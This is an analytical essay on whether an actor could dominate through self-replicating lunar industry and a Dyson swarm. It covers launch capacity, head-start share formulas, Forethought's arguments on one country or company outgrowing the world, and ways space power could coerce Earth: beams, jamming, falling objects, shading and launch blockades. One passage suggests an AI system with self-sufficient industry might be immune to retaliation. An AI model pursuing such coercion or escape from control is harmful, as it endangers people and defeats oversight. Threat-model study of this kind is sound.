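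Musk told investors in August that robotic factories on the Moon would come "faster than you think", but his timelines do not always hold up (Kovac, 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, told Kovac that the idea was not ludicrous, because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch and the Moon's low gravity would save much of it. That is a weak argument, since propellant is a small part of the cost of a Falcon launch. A better one is that electromagnets could replace the rocket.

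None of this exists as working hardware on the Moon. NASA, which plans a permanent base there, chose eight companies in November to compete for lunar delivery contracts worth up to $10 billion over the next decade. Osmonbekov describes a first phase of robotic scouting, followed by power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032. These deliveries will raise the landed mass above Apollo's 45 tons, more than half of which was rockets and fuel that took the crews home. But a ton of living quarters adds as much to landed mass as a ton of refinery equipment, so an assessor also needs the cargo lists.

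Work with materials in space is at an early stage. Between 2021 and 2023, a NASA experiment on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026) lists a test bed for making semiconductors that flew on a Falcon 9 in July, and a repair that astronauts made to the space station's broken robot arm in June. In a lunar factory without a crew, robots would have to do such repairs. The best early sign might be a mine or factory on Earth that robots run and repair for months without anyone going in.

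SpaceX could afford to try. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company will spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital investment in the last quarter of 2026 alone. But under its plan, the hardest parts would still be made on Earth, including the chips that AI satellites need to compute. Even if everything in the filing worked, SpaceX would have high closure by mass but would not achieve breakout, because it would still depend on Earth for those parts.

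### Worked example: a seed and a year of launches

Going from low orbit to the Moon's surface takes a change in speed of about 6 kilometres a second. Methane engines like Starship's expel their exhaust at about 3.7 kilometres a second, so propellant has to make up four-fifths of the starting mass. If tanks, engines and landing legs take half of the rest, a tenth of the starting mass reaches the Moon as cargo. The figures below assume that every launch serves the Moon and that each Starship carries 100 tons to low orbit. The daily rate is Musk's forecast for about August 2027, reported by Fortune (2026).

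| Launches in a year | Tons to low orbit | Tons of cargo on the Moon | Number of 100-ton seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon rockets today | 2,500 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Starship once a day | 36,500 | 3,650 | 36 |
| Starship 10,000 times | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Today's rockets lift enough mass to orbit each year for two of NASA's lunar seeds. The 7,400 tons SpaceX has launched since 2023 would have been enough for seven. Transport beyond low orbit is still missing. It would require large cargo landers and probably refuelling, which several companies are working on. The seed itself is also missing, and launching even 400 times as much mass would not provide it, because no one has a set of machines that could refine lunar soil and make all of its own parts.

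A dominant share of launches doesn't show that a company is close to self-replication, though treating it as if it does is the usual error. The error is present when an assessment includes a company's share of mass to orbit but no figure for closure, the fraction of its own parts and materials that an industrial system can produce. Launch capacity still matters to the outcome because it determines who could deliver a working seed first and how much an industry that still needs imports can grow.

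Cheap launches could delay breakout by removing the commercial reason for it. At $250 per kilogram to orbit, landing a kilogram on the Moon would cost about $2,500 in launches. An AI chip on its board weighs a kilogram or two and sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a company that wanted only profit would keep buying chips from Earth. Building a chip plant on the Moon would therefore be a stronger sign that a company was seeking breakout than any number of launches.

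## Working out what share a head start would win

Dominance depends on how large an industry becomes compared with its rivals. To estimate that, an assessor needs the industry's doubling time, the relative sizes of the actors when they start, and the time between their starts.

### The basic calculation

Suppose two actors draw on the same pool of sunlight and material. Each doubles its industry every T years, and the leader starts L years before the follower. A is the size of the leader's seed divided by the size of the follower's. When the follower starts, the leader has already doubled L ÷ T times, so it is A × 2^(L/T) times as large. After that both grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them stays the same until the pool runs out. The leader's share of what the two have taken is

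share = A × 2^(L/T) ÷ (1 + A × 2^(L/T))

If the seeds are the same size, A is 1 and only the head start, measured in doubling times, matters.

| Doubling time | Leader's share with a one-year lead | Leader's share with a five-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% | 67% |
| 3 years | 56% | 76% |
| 2 years | 59% | 85% |
| 1 year | 67% | 97% |
| 8 months | 74% | over 99% |
| 1 month | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

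The engineering studies support doubling times of one to three years. At those rates, a one-year lead wins between 56 and 67 per cent, which is a majority but leaves a strong rival. The five-year lead in the asteroid-mining scenario wins 76 to 97 per cent.

The same calculation can also give the lead needed to win a particular share. An actor with 60 per cent of the combined industry is 1.5 times as large as its rival. To hold 90 per cent it must be nine times as large, so it has to grow sixfold before the rival starts, which takes about 2.6 doublings. It therefore needs a lead of about 2.6 years if industry doubles every year, nearly eight years if it doubles every three, and about 11 weeks if it doubles every month.

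The formula covers only two actors. If three rivals of equal size all start a year after the leader and everyone doubles yearly, the leader gets a 40 per cent share, compared with 67 per cent against a single rival.

It also leaves out the size of the pool. A small pool, such as the few places on the Moon with ice, could run out before a follower arrives, and the leader would then get all of it. The Sun's light is a very large pool. An actor that collects a thousandth of it needs ten more doublings to collect the rest, and half of the pool goes in the last doubling, so rivals have decades to change the outcome. Analysts who overlook this tend to give the leader's share as a percentage without specifying the pool.

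### When growth speeds up or slows down

Forethought's paper on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, by Tom Davidson, argues that an economy able to build its own workers would probably grow faster and faster. The paper's equation is

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is the size of an economy at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so a larger economy grows faster. Eventually the equation gives an infinite economy, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

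Suppose that on a given day the leader has 60 units of industry and the follower has 40. By the time the leader has grown fourfold to 240, the follower has doubled to 80, and the leader's share has risen from 60 to 75 per cent. When the leader reaches 960, the follower has 107 and the leader's share is 90 per cent. If both had doubled at the same steady rate, the leader's share would have stayed at 60 per cent.

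This follows from the share formula. Both economies follow the same path, with the leader a fixed number of years ahead, but the doubling time keeps shrinking, so that lead contains more and more doublings. In Forethought's example, one economy is 50 per cent larger than another. At 3 per cent growth, it is 14 years ahead. If growth accelerates until both economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as the other.

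It is uncertain whether industry in space would grow like this. Factories that only make copies of themselves double in number at a steady rate, and the growth rate rises only if later factories are better than earlier ones.

Growth can also be slower than exponential. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm that machines build on Mars and launch with electromagnetic tracks. The tracks can launch only a limited number of satellites at a time, so the swarm grows by about the same amount each year. If the swarm sends 30 per cent of its power back to Mars, exponential growth begins only after 115 years. If it sends 10 per cent, exponential growth does not begin within 125 years. Under steady growth of this kind, an actor with a five-year lead has 53 per cent of the total after 45 years, and its share keeps falling towards half. An assessor therefore has to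 find out what limits growth before using the table above.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's first argument is that if countries' economic growth accelerates, the largest economy on Earth would grow fastest and end up with over 99 per cent of world output. The paper then considers four objections.

Trade raises the threshold for a country or bloc to more than half of world output. If the United States, with about a quarter, grew alone while everyone else traded, the others would together form the larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could pass the threshold, and cites Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 per cent to 8 between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72 per cent, or China to 67. The comparison is weak, since Britain started from such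 a small share and took four centuries. The paper notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half, but the figures it lists add up to 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on firms in several countries. Forethought replies that ending trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but the largest economy would still be the largest. If output then doubled every year, it would recover in 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. This reply assumes that both sides would lose about equally, but a leader cut off from the machines that print chips could lose far more than a bloc that kept them.

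Forethought finds the objection from diffusion most persuasive. Followers can copy technology that leaders have to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States during their catch-up decades. Copying is hard to prevent, because a rival can train its own AI on the outputs of any model it can pay to use and take apart any robot it can buy.

Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the leading country. American AI companies could earn a great deal by directing workers in German factories, but the robots those workers built would be in Germany and would build more robots there. Forethought thinks that a bloc, or a small group that had seized power and wanted to outgrow everyone else, might prevent such sales by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

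Others think that diffusion would be too slow to matter. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that someone could win a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI improved gradually. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* addresses why no one won one during the Industrial Revolution. Spies and imitators then had decades to steal from a whole economy, whereas a single company could keep its AI discoveries to itself for the few months or years that mattered. The review also notes that secrecy has a drawback, since a company that sells nothing may lose to competitors that sell.

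The diffusion of technology to rivals limits L in the share formula. If rivals need a year to copy a new machine and industry doubles yearly, the leader gets about two-thirds. If industry doubles monthly, the same year gives the leader nearly everything, but rivals with good AI could probably copy faster too. The leader's share therefore depends on how long copying takes relative to one doubling, which no one can measure until the machines exist.

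The last objection is that a bloc formed to outgrow everyone else would set a precedent for its own members to split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people joined to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its country from breaking away. The objection seems stronger for a group of states that build a lunar industry together, because they would have no common government to stop a split.

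The paper's second argument is that a country with only, say, 60 per cent of world output might take nearly all of the solar system's resources, though Forethought leaves open whether it could. Rivals that expected to be dominated would try to take their own share, but the leader might reassure them by committing to respect their sovereignty. If everyone grows at the same rate, the share formula implies that a country needs a lead of about six doubling times to go from 60 per cent to 99. A shorter lead would be enough only if being first brought some further advantage.

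### Whether one company could do it

A company starts from much further behind. Forethought puts the world's productive capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. It imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of capital, and then has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end of that time.

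In the share formula, A is 1/400 and L ÷ T is nine, which gives the company 56 per cent if the rest of the world does not grow in the meantime. Its success depends almost entirely on the monthly doubling, because with a one-year doubling time it would have only $1.7 trillion, or 0.4 per cent.

Forethought thinks doubling that fast is unlikely soon after AI reaches human level, when it expects a doubling time of about a year. In a later note, it says the nine months should start after a further burst of progress in AI software, which makes faster doubling more plausible. The company would also have to keep its monopoly and fend off its government. Expanding into space would not help it meet the deadline, because the journey to the main asteroid belt alone takes a year or more.

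### What it costs to catch up

Some writers on space governance measure a head start by how much a rival would have to spend to catch up. In one estimate, an actor that keeps using power from its solar collectors for mining has about 80 times the original collector area after four years, and 150 times after five. If the first mover had invested $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

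These figures fit the share formula. Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling every 7.6 months, and growing 150-fold in five years means doubling every 8.3 months. Both are close to the eight and a half months implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about taking Mercury apart. But the estimate depends on those assumptions. If doubling took one to three years instead, a four-year delay would multiply the cost by 2.5 to 16, so the rival would need at most $8 billion.

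Early in the process, counting finished equipment can badly understate a lead. With Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year build time, power at first rises in five-year steps, so someone counting collectors in year four would see no growth. But a rival that matched only the leader's finished collectors at that point would end up about 50 times smaller, because the leader would also have four years of mined material on its way to becoming collectors.

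Getting enough equipment off Earth may be a bigger obstacle to catching up than money, since SpaceX alone plans to invest up to $40 billion in a single quarter. Suppose the leader lands one self-sufficient 100-ton seed on the Moon and sends nothing more, and four years later a rival begins landing 36 a year, about what one Starship launch a day would allow.

Seeds that arrive later have less time to multiply, so an endless stream of them is worth only as many as arrive in 1.44 doubling times. If industry doubles every 7.6 months, the rival's stream is worth 33 seeds against the leader's 80, and the rival ends up with a 29 per cent share. If industry doubles every year, the stream is worth 52 seeds against the leader's 16, and the rival's share is 76 per cent. A rival with far more launch capacity can therefore overcome a late start unless industry doubles very fast.

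### Whether rivals would wait

Critics of the claim doubt there would be a long gap, because every country able to build self-replicating industry would start at once. Early moves towards orbital data centres fit this view. EvoDefence's *Orbital compute briefing* dates SpaceX's application for its satellites to January 2026 and Blue Origin's to 19 March, and China has trial satellites in orbit.

But a rival that could in theory respond quickly can still fall years behind. In 2014, before it reused boosters, SpaceX launched under 10 per cent of the world's mass to orbit. Everyone could see in December 2015 that it had recovered a Falcon 9 booster, yet *Outsourcing the final frontier* puts the company about ten years ahead of its competitors today. Reusing rockets pays only if they fly often, and for a long time there were too few customers to justify it. SpaceX created its own demand with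 its Starlink communications satellites, which flew on 72 per cent of its launches in 2025. Rivals might delay in the same way if a lunar factory looked unprofitable to everyone except the actor that wanted it for power.

States can decide to bear such losses. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the cost of developing rockets keeps new competitors out, but that China is able and willing to spend enough to create rivals to the American leaders. Leading states have also lost their lead before. *Outsourcing the final frontier* charts the sea trade between Europe and Asia, which Portugal dominated in the 1500s before the Dutch and later the English overtook it.

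### Advantages of arriving first

Being first might bring advantages beyond extra time to grow. A podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) discusses scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, robots suited to space, and material that no longer has to come from Earth. The share formula already includes the last of these, because the industry grows by using local material, so adding it as a separate advantage would count it twice.

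Experience could also shorten the leader's doubling time. SpaceX learns from every launch, and rivals that fly less often learn more slowly. The size of this advantage depends on how much of that knowledge stays private. A competitor could see from Earth that a certain kind of lunar mine works, but not how its operators stopped dust from ruining the bearings.

How much scarce sites matter depends on the stage. Geostationary satellites, which each stay above one point on the equator, all share a single ring around Earth. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how Intelsat, an American-led satellite organisation, used early registrations to secure priority there. *Outsourcing the final frontier* points out that SpaceX, with close to 10,000 satellites in orbit and 42,000 planned, is taking up low orbits and radio frequencies that later entrants would need. On the Moon, several countries want the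 same few polar sites with ice. A first mover could occupy such places to delay rivals and so lengthen L.

Scarcity matters much less for a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest collectors made of film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Enough iron film to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance would weigh about 3 × 10^20 kilograms, a seventh as much as the asteroid belt, not counting supports. A company that held the best asteroids would still leave plenty for others. Late starters could even place their collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's, as long as the equipment survived the heat. The leader would probably have to use force to keep rivals out of so large a space.

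### Worked example: from a lead in AI to a share of sunlight

Country A builds AI that can run factories two years before country B does. Both countries expect their lunar industries to double every year once they reach full closure. An analyst who assumes seeds of equal size and puts the two-year lead straight into the formula gives A an 80 per cent share.

Treating a lead in AI as a lead in space is an error, because both countries still have to design, launch and complete a lunar industry. Suppose A has a two-year lead in AI and takes eight years to do this, but B takes only seven because it copies A's designs and avoids its mistakes. A then reaches full closure only one year before B, and its share falls to 67 per cent. Assessments that take L from the release dates of AI models usually contain this error. The dates of the first landings can also mislead, since the country that lands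 first may not be the first to reach closure.

Now suppose B also spends more and reaches closure with 200 tons of industry, compared with A's 100. A has doubled once to 200 tons by the time B starts, so the two are equal and each gets 50 per cent.

All these estimates assume that both industries grow at the same rate. If B's newer design doubles every 10.8 months instead of every 12, the ratio between them keeps changing and the formula no longer applies. Forty-five years after its start, B would catch a thousandth of the Sun's light, and A would have only 3 per cent of the combined total. But if A copied the better design ten years after B's start, both would grow at the same rate from then on and A would keep 32 per cent.

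## Judging whether solar power in space means power over Earth

The fourth premise is that whoever holds most of the collected solar energy can force people on Earth to give in. "Power" here means both watts and control over others, and having a lot of one does not necessarily bring the other. An assessor should first work out how many watts the owner would have, then ask, for each way of using them, what the owner could do to a government that refused a demand.

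### The energy accounts

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* gives the Sun's output as about 3.85 × 10^26 watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13. A thousandth of the Sun's output is therefore about two million times what reaches Earth and 19 billion times what humanity uses. If a swarm of solar collectors caught that much and turned a fifth of it into electricity, its owner would have nearly four billion times the power humanity uses now.

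The owner could affect Earth with far less. The table assumes the same 100-ton seed and collectors as the earlier growth estimates.

| What the industry could do | Doublings | Years, if each doubling takes one to three |
|---|---|---|
| Power all the data centres projected for 2030 (about 200 gigawatts) | 13 | 13–39 |
| Match humanity's present power use | 20 | 20–59 |
| Build a sunshade that dims Earth by a quarter of a per cent | 21 | 21–63 |
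| Generate as much extra power as Earth could absorb with about 2°C of warming | 25 | 25–76 |
| Collect as much sunlight as falls on Earth | 30 | 30–91 |
| Catch a thousandth of the Sun's light | 51 | 51–154 |

Anything that would change life on Earth comes in the first 25 or so doublings of solar power in space. Later doublings add energy that Earth could not safely receive. It is therefore a mistake to treat a large swarm's power multiple as a measure of control over Earth. The sign of this mistake is an assessment that gives a ratio of watts without identifying anything the swarm's owner could threaten to do or sell.

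### Computation and research

Computation is probably the earliest way to turn solar power in space into power over Earth, because only data has to be sent down. The owner must build collectors, radiators and chips, and chips are the part a lunar industry would need to import for longest. Heat is another reason to move computing off Earth. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) points out that computing produces heat in proportion to its scale and speed, and that Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space.

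Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that AI chips on Earth could eventually use about 300,000 times as much energy as they did then, and that capturing all the Sun's light would allow a billion times more than that. On those figures, a swarm of solar collectors capturing a thousandth of the Sun's light could run about a million times as much computing as Earth could.

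The same note, however, estimates that better software could make computing about a trillion times more productive, and better chips another million times. A rival on Earth whose software was a million times more efficient would match the swarm. Such a large gap is unlikely to last if the swarm's owner can copy the rival's software, but comparing only energy leaves out software, the factor with the most room to improve.

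Research results also have to be put to use before they give anyone power. A new weapon has to be built in a factory. Governments can inspect a factory on Earth, and a weapon built on the Moon has to cross space to get here. Computer attacks are the exception, since they can travel over the same link as the data. But a message from the far side of the Sun takes nearly 17 minutes to reach Earth, which hardly matters for research but is too slow for a fight over a network.

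### Goods and services sold to Earth

A supplier has leverage only if its customers cannot do without the product and cannot soon replace it. Metals from asteroids would mostly fail this test because Earth has the same elements, and buyers can stockpile them, recycle them or reopen mines.

AI services are a more serious case. Suppose ministries, banks and factories came to depend on computers in orbit, and data centres on the ground closed because they cost more. A cut-off would then cause harm within minutes, and replacing the capacity could take years.

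Until breakout, the owner also needs supplies from its customers on Earth, such as chips, so each side can hurt the other by ending trade. After breakout, the owner no longer needs those supplies and can stop selling while losing only income, so the same contract gives it much more leverage.

### Energy beamed down

A power satellite turns sunlight into electricity and then into microwaves, and an antenna several kilometres wide turns the microwaves back into electricity on the ground. *Feasibility of Small-Scale Space Based Solar Power (SBSP) Systems* (Baxter, Ward and White, 2026), a study for the British government, gives the losses at each stage for a small design planned for 2040. The cells convert 37 per cent of 350 megawatts of sunlight into electricity. The transmitter turns 69 per cent of that into microwaves, and 98 per cent of the microwaves get through the air. The receiver catches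 64 per cent of what arrives and converts 95 per cent of that into electricity.

About 52 megawatts, or 15 per cent, reach the grid. The other five designs in the comparison deliver 12 to 20 per cent, according to their makers. The small design's receiver is 3.4 kilometres wide, so it yields less than 6 watts per square metre of ground, about what a British solar farm averages.

Larger systems need less land for each unit of power they deliver. One design in NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) delivers 2 gigawatts from a satellite that weighs 5,900 tons and carries 11.5 square kilometres of panels. Ten thousand of these would meet humanity's present energy use. Together they would weigh 59 million tons, which a lunar industry could reach in about 19 doublings. But their receivers would cover some 280,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Italy, on land belonging to the countries the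 satellites' owner hopes to control. Each country could refuse to build receivers, or build ones that work with any supplier. Frazer-Nash's *Space Based Solar Power* suggests that sharing power sources may improve security against hostile states.

Price also limits the leverage, because customers who can generate power more cheaply at home have little to fear from losing the supply from space. Baxter and colleagues expect electricity from a first small system in 2030 to cost £335 to £595 per megawatt-hour, falling to between £87 and £129 by 2040, with launch costs accounting for over half of the uncertainty.

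The technology is also young. *The Chinese scientists hoping to use a space solar plant to power the world* (Ling, 2026) reports that a team at Xidian University in China can send power 100 metres through the air, and that the team's leader calls the obstacles and costs of doing so from orbit staggering. Live Science's *'We're not a competitor to fusion. We are fusion'* reported in October that projects in China, Japan, Britain and the United States aim for test launches within five years.

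The first customers will probably be those with few alternatives. The Pentagon has chosen Katalyst Space to demonstrate beaming power to remote places (Jewett, 2026, *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program*). In September, the startup Star Catcher was preparing to test a power grid in orbit (Leong, 2026, *SpaceX To Launch Prototype Laser Grid For AI Data Centers In Space*). A remote base would not yet depend on power from space if it kept its diesel generators.

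### Beams and falling objects as threats

According to *Safety and Environmental*, by the industry body Space Energy Initiative, a power beam would peak below 250 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of the strongest sunlight, and could not be used as a weapon. That may be true of one satellite but not of a fleet. Twenty such beams aimed at the same place could deliver 5,000 watts per square metre, about five times full sunlight. Baxter and colleagues decided against pointing several satellites at one receiver partly because the combined beam would break regulatory limits. An inspector therefore needs to know who can re-aim the fleet, as well as how strong each beam is.

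Jamming takes much less energy than burning and is likely to come first. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that a Chinese design for very narrow, steerable power beams could also jam military communications.

Distance protects Earth from a swarm near the Sun. Even a perfect beam spreads, roughly according to

width of the spot = 2.4 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the transmitter

At the 5.2-centimetre wavelength that many power-satellite designs use, a transmitter halfway to the Sun would have to be about 1,400 kilometres wide to fit its beam into a 6.7-kilometre receiver. Laser beams spread far less, but clouds block them. The owner could put relay stations close to Earth, but rivals could reach them there.

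Objects that fall from the Moon's distance hit the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres a second, carrying about 14 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. They take about three days to arrive, and objects from the asteroid belt take months or years. States with nuclear weapons can already do as much damage within half an hour, yet none of them dominates the world, because others can strike back. Threats from space therefore add most to the power of an owner with nothing on Earth to lose. Companies have offices here and states have cities, but an AI system with self-sufficient industry might have nothing here that others could strike.

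### Shading and the race to inner orbits

A swarm could also take light from other collectors. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives a way to estimate how much light collectors in random orbits would block. If A is their total area and R their distance from the Sun, then

τ = A ÷ (4πR²)

and anything farther out loses a share of its light equal to 1 − e^(−τ). A swarm with a thousandth of full coverage costs its outer neighbours 0.1 per cent. If the collectors had half the area of the full sphere, the loss would be 39 per cent. Accidental shading is therefore trivial until about nine doublings after the swarm catches its first thousandth.

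Deliberately shading one rival is difficult. A collector nearer the Sun orbits faster than the rival and soon drifts out of line, unless it uses engines or the pressure of sunlight to stay aligned. A collector at Earth's distance from the Sun casts a full shadow only about 108 times as long as the collector is wide. To keep a rival in shadow permanently, the owner would have to fill a whole band of orbits with collectors.

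A latecomer could use much less material than the leader by building its swarm closer to the Sun, inside the leader's. At Mercury's distance, blocking a given share of the Sun's light takes about a seventh of the area needed at Earth's distance. The leader could respond by moving closer still.

Heat limits any race to put solar panels closer to the Sun. A dark flat panel that cools from both sides settles at about 60°C at Earth's distance and 260°C at Mercury's. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* notes how strongly the efficiency of solar cells depends on their temperature. Ordinary silicon cells lose around 0.4 per cent of their output per degree, so at 260°C they would produce almost nothing. Designs with mirrors, radiators or tougher cells could go closer, so whoever had the best heat-resistant design would win, and that need not be the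 first mover.

Besides competing with other swarm owners, an owner could shade Earth. *Dyson Dots & Geoengineering* (Kennedy, 2013) proposed a sunshade against global warming, stationed just sunward of the point, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where an object can stay between Earth and the Sun. It would cover some 700,000 square kilometres, weigh more than 200 million tons and cut Earth's sunlight by at least a quarter of a per cent. A cut of 5 per cent would need 20 times the area, or only four or five more doublings. Shading Earth would be a slow and conspicuous means of coercion, and it would harm the owner's friends on Earth as much as its enemies.

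### Whether Earth would settle the matter first

Some of these routes could work but come too late to matter. One writer on space governance divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. An actor could win control of Earth in the first stage through AI or self-replicating machines, the solar system in the second through a Dyson swarm, and the galaxy in the third. The writer estimates that about 70 per cent of the future will be determined in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

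Tom Davidson has suggested that space may add little, because Earth has so much room for growth that accelerating growth could produce a winner there. The writer replies that growth on Earth eventually reaches a ceiling, after which growth in space continues.

Waste heat limits how much energy from space can be used on Earth. Averaged over its whole surface, Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. An extra 1 per cent is 2.4 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10^15 watts in total, which is 60 times humanity's present energy use. On the usual estimates of how the climate responds, that much extra heat would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C. Energy use on Earth can therefore double only about six times before its waste heat alone causes this warming. A government willing to accept twice the heating could double energy use only once more.

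In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) consider the extreme case of a planet where energy use keeps growing by about 1 per cent a year. They calculate that waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. If energy use doubled every year instead, it would reach the same level in about 14 years.

These figures apply to energy that is new to Earth's surface, such as nuclear power or power beamed from orbit. Solar panels on the ground usually add much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* explains that they still add some, because they absorb light that the ground would have reflected.

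The amount of heat a solar panel adds depends on how much light the ground beneath it would have reflected. A panel that reflects 10 per cent of the light and converts 20 per cent to electricity adds 0.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity on land that reflects 15 per cent. On bright sand that reflects 35 per cent, the same panel adds 1.25 watts, so a desert solar farm is still subject to the limit.

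If each watt generated adds a quarter of a watt of heat, the ceiling rises to about 240 times present energy use. Some estimates of Earth's potential are higher. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could run on 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would be 500 times present use. Forethought's note on physical limits allows for 3,000 times. Even with panels on dark ground, that would add nearly 30 watts of heat per square metre, an eighth of all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

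But a leader could dominate before reaching Earth's limit. Suppose output and energy use grow together, and the leader starts with 60 per cent of both. If growth accelerates as in Forethought's equation, and nobody copies anybody else, the leader has 98 per cent by the time the world economy has grown 60-fold. If everyone grows at the same steady rate, the leader still has 60 per cent. Davidson is right in the first case, but in the second no one dominates yet when Earth reaches its limit, and space could determine who does.

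Growth on Earth might get there quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build and that could double in weeks. At four weeks per doubling, six doublings take less than half a year. But power is only one input. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder treats the time each sector needs to replace its own capital as a limit on the growth of the whole economy.

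Industry in space starts from a much smaller base than industry on Earth. If both doubled every year from the same date, Earth would reach its limit of 60 times present energy use in six years, while a 100-ton seed in space would take about 25 years to supply as much. Earth would still have more power than the swarm for nearly two decades after reaching its limit.

The division into 70 and 30 per cent is a subjective judgement, not based on any calculation. It also covers outcomes that are not seizures of power, such as an agreement to share the solar system. Reading the numbers as the chances of one actor winning assumes that a contest undecided on Earth would almost always produce a single winner in space. The earlier share calculation gives little support for that assumption, because at realistic doubling times an actor with a one-year lead would still face a strong rival.

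A large enough swarm would also warm Earth, because its panels radiate heat. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a partial sphere beyond the orbit of Mars, generating 4 per cent of the Sun's output, would raise Earth's temperature by less than 3°C. People on Earth would have reason to object long before the partial sphere was complete.

### Why a young swarm might have little power

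Sceptics doubt that a swarm could be used to dominate anyone in its early decades. Its collectors would be thin and hard to repair, and one fault in shared software could disable them all. Frazer-Nash lists threats to power satellites in space and through their supply chains, ground stations and networks, though it notes that being in orbit protects them from some physical dangers. A swarm spread over millions of kilometres would be harder to destroy than a single power satellite, but no less exposed to a cyberattack.

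Until breakout, an owner that threatened Earth would also risk losing its supply of chips. An owner with vast energy but weaker AI than its opponents on the ground might even lose control of its machines through the radio link.

These objections are strong while the swarm still imports its chips, but they lose most of their force once it is self-sufficient and its AI is as good as any on Earth. An assessor should therefore give the fourth premise a separate probability for each stage of growth, low before breakout and higher afterwards. Someone who gives a single figure is usually assuming, without saying so, that the swarm is already mature.

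### Signs that energy is becoming leverage

The most useful sign is whether alternatives on Earth remain available. Dependence grows when power plants and data centres close because supplies from space are cheaper, when receivers work with only one company's satellites, or when armed forces drop their backup generators. This dependence becomes more dangerous if the supplier stops needing imports from Earth or becomes able to re-aim beams without a customer's consent.

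Baxter and colleagues cite a forecast that peak demand in Britain will reach 119 gigawatts in 2050. Suppose satellites supply 12 gigawatts of that, and plants on the ground can produce at most 115. If the satellites' owner cuts the supply, Britain is 4 gigawatts short, or 3 per cent, which it could cover by paying factories to pause. Now suppose satellites supply 40 gigawatts and plant closures have left only 85 gigawatts of capacity on the ground. A cutoff then leaves Britain 34 gigawatts short, or 29 per cent, and the country faces blackouts until it builds replacements.

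The satellites' share of supply has risen a little more than threefold, from 10 to 34 per cent, but the shortage has grown more than eightfold. Dependence should therefore be measured by the shortage that remains when every source on the ground is running, and by the time needed to fill it, not by share of supply. Ownership also matters. If three independent companies supplied the 40 gigawatts equally, a cut-off by one of them would leave Britain about 7 gigawatts short, or 6 per cent.

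## Judging whether a first mover could block other launches

The fifth premise is that rivals stay out of space or fall too far behind to matter. At realistic doubling times, a rival that starts a year late still wins at least a third of the total. A leader could change that result through *launch denial*, preventing others from reaching or passing through Earth orbit.

### What a blockade adds to a lead

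A complete blockade extends the first mover's head start by as long as it lasts. If industry doubles every year, a one-year lead gives the first mover a 67 per cent share. Blocking all the rival's launches for five more years extends the lead to six years and raises the share to 98 per cent. If industry doubles every three years, the same six-year lead gives only 80 per cent.

A leaky blockade achieves much less. A rival that gets a fraction f of its equipment through loses

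log₂(1 ÷ f)

doublings. Losing half the equipment costs one doubling and losing 90 per cent costs 3.3. The rival can make up these losses by sending two or ten times as much. A common error is to treat launches that become riskier or dearer as launches that stop. An assessment that makes this error gives a rise in launch costs but no estimate of the fraction that gets through.

The assessor also has to ask whether the method would stop the first mover's own launches, because a first mover that has not reached breakout still needs supplies from Earth.

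| Method | Effect on the blocker's own launches | What rivals could do |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | Endangers them equally | Shield their rockets, or stop the flights that carry the debris |
| Interceptors in orbit | None | Blind or destroy them, or launch many rockets and decoys at once |
| Lasers in orbit | None | Blind or destroy them |
| Strikes or sabotage at launch sites | None, unless rivals strike back | Spread out their sites, repair them, retaliate |

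### How debris threatens a rocket

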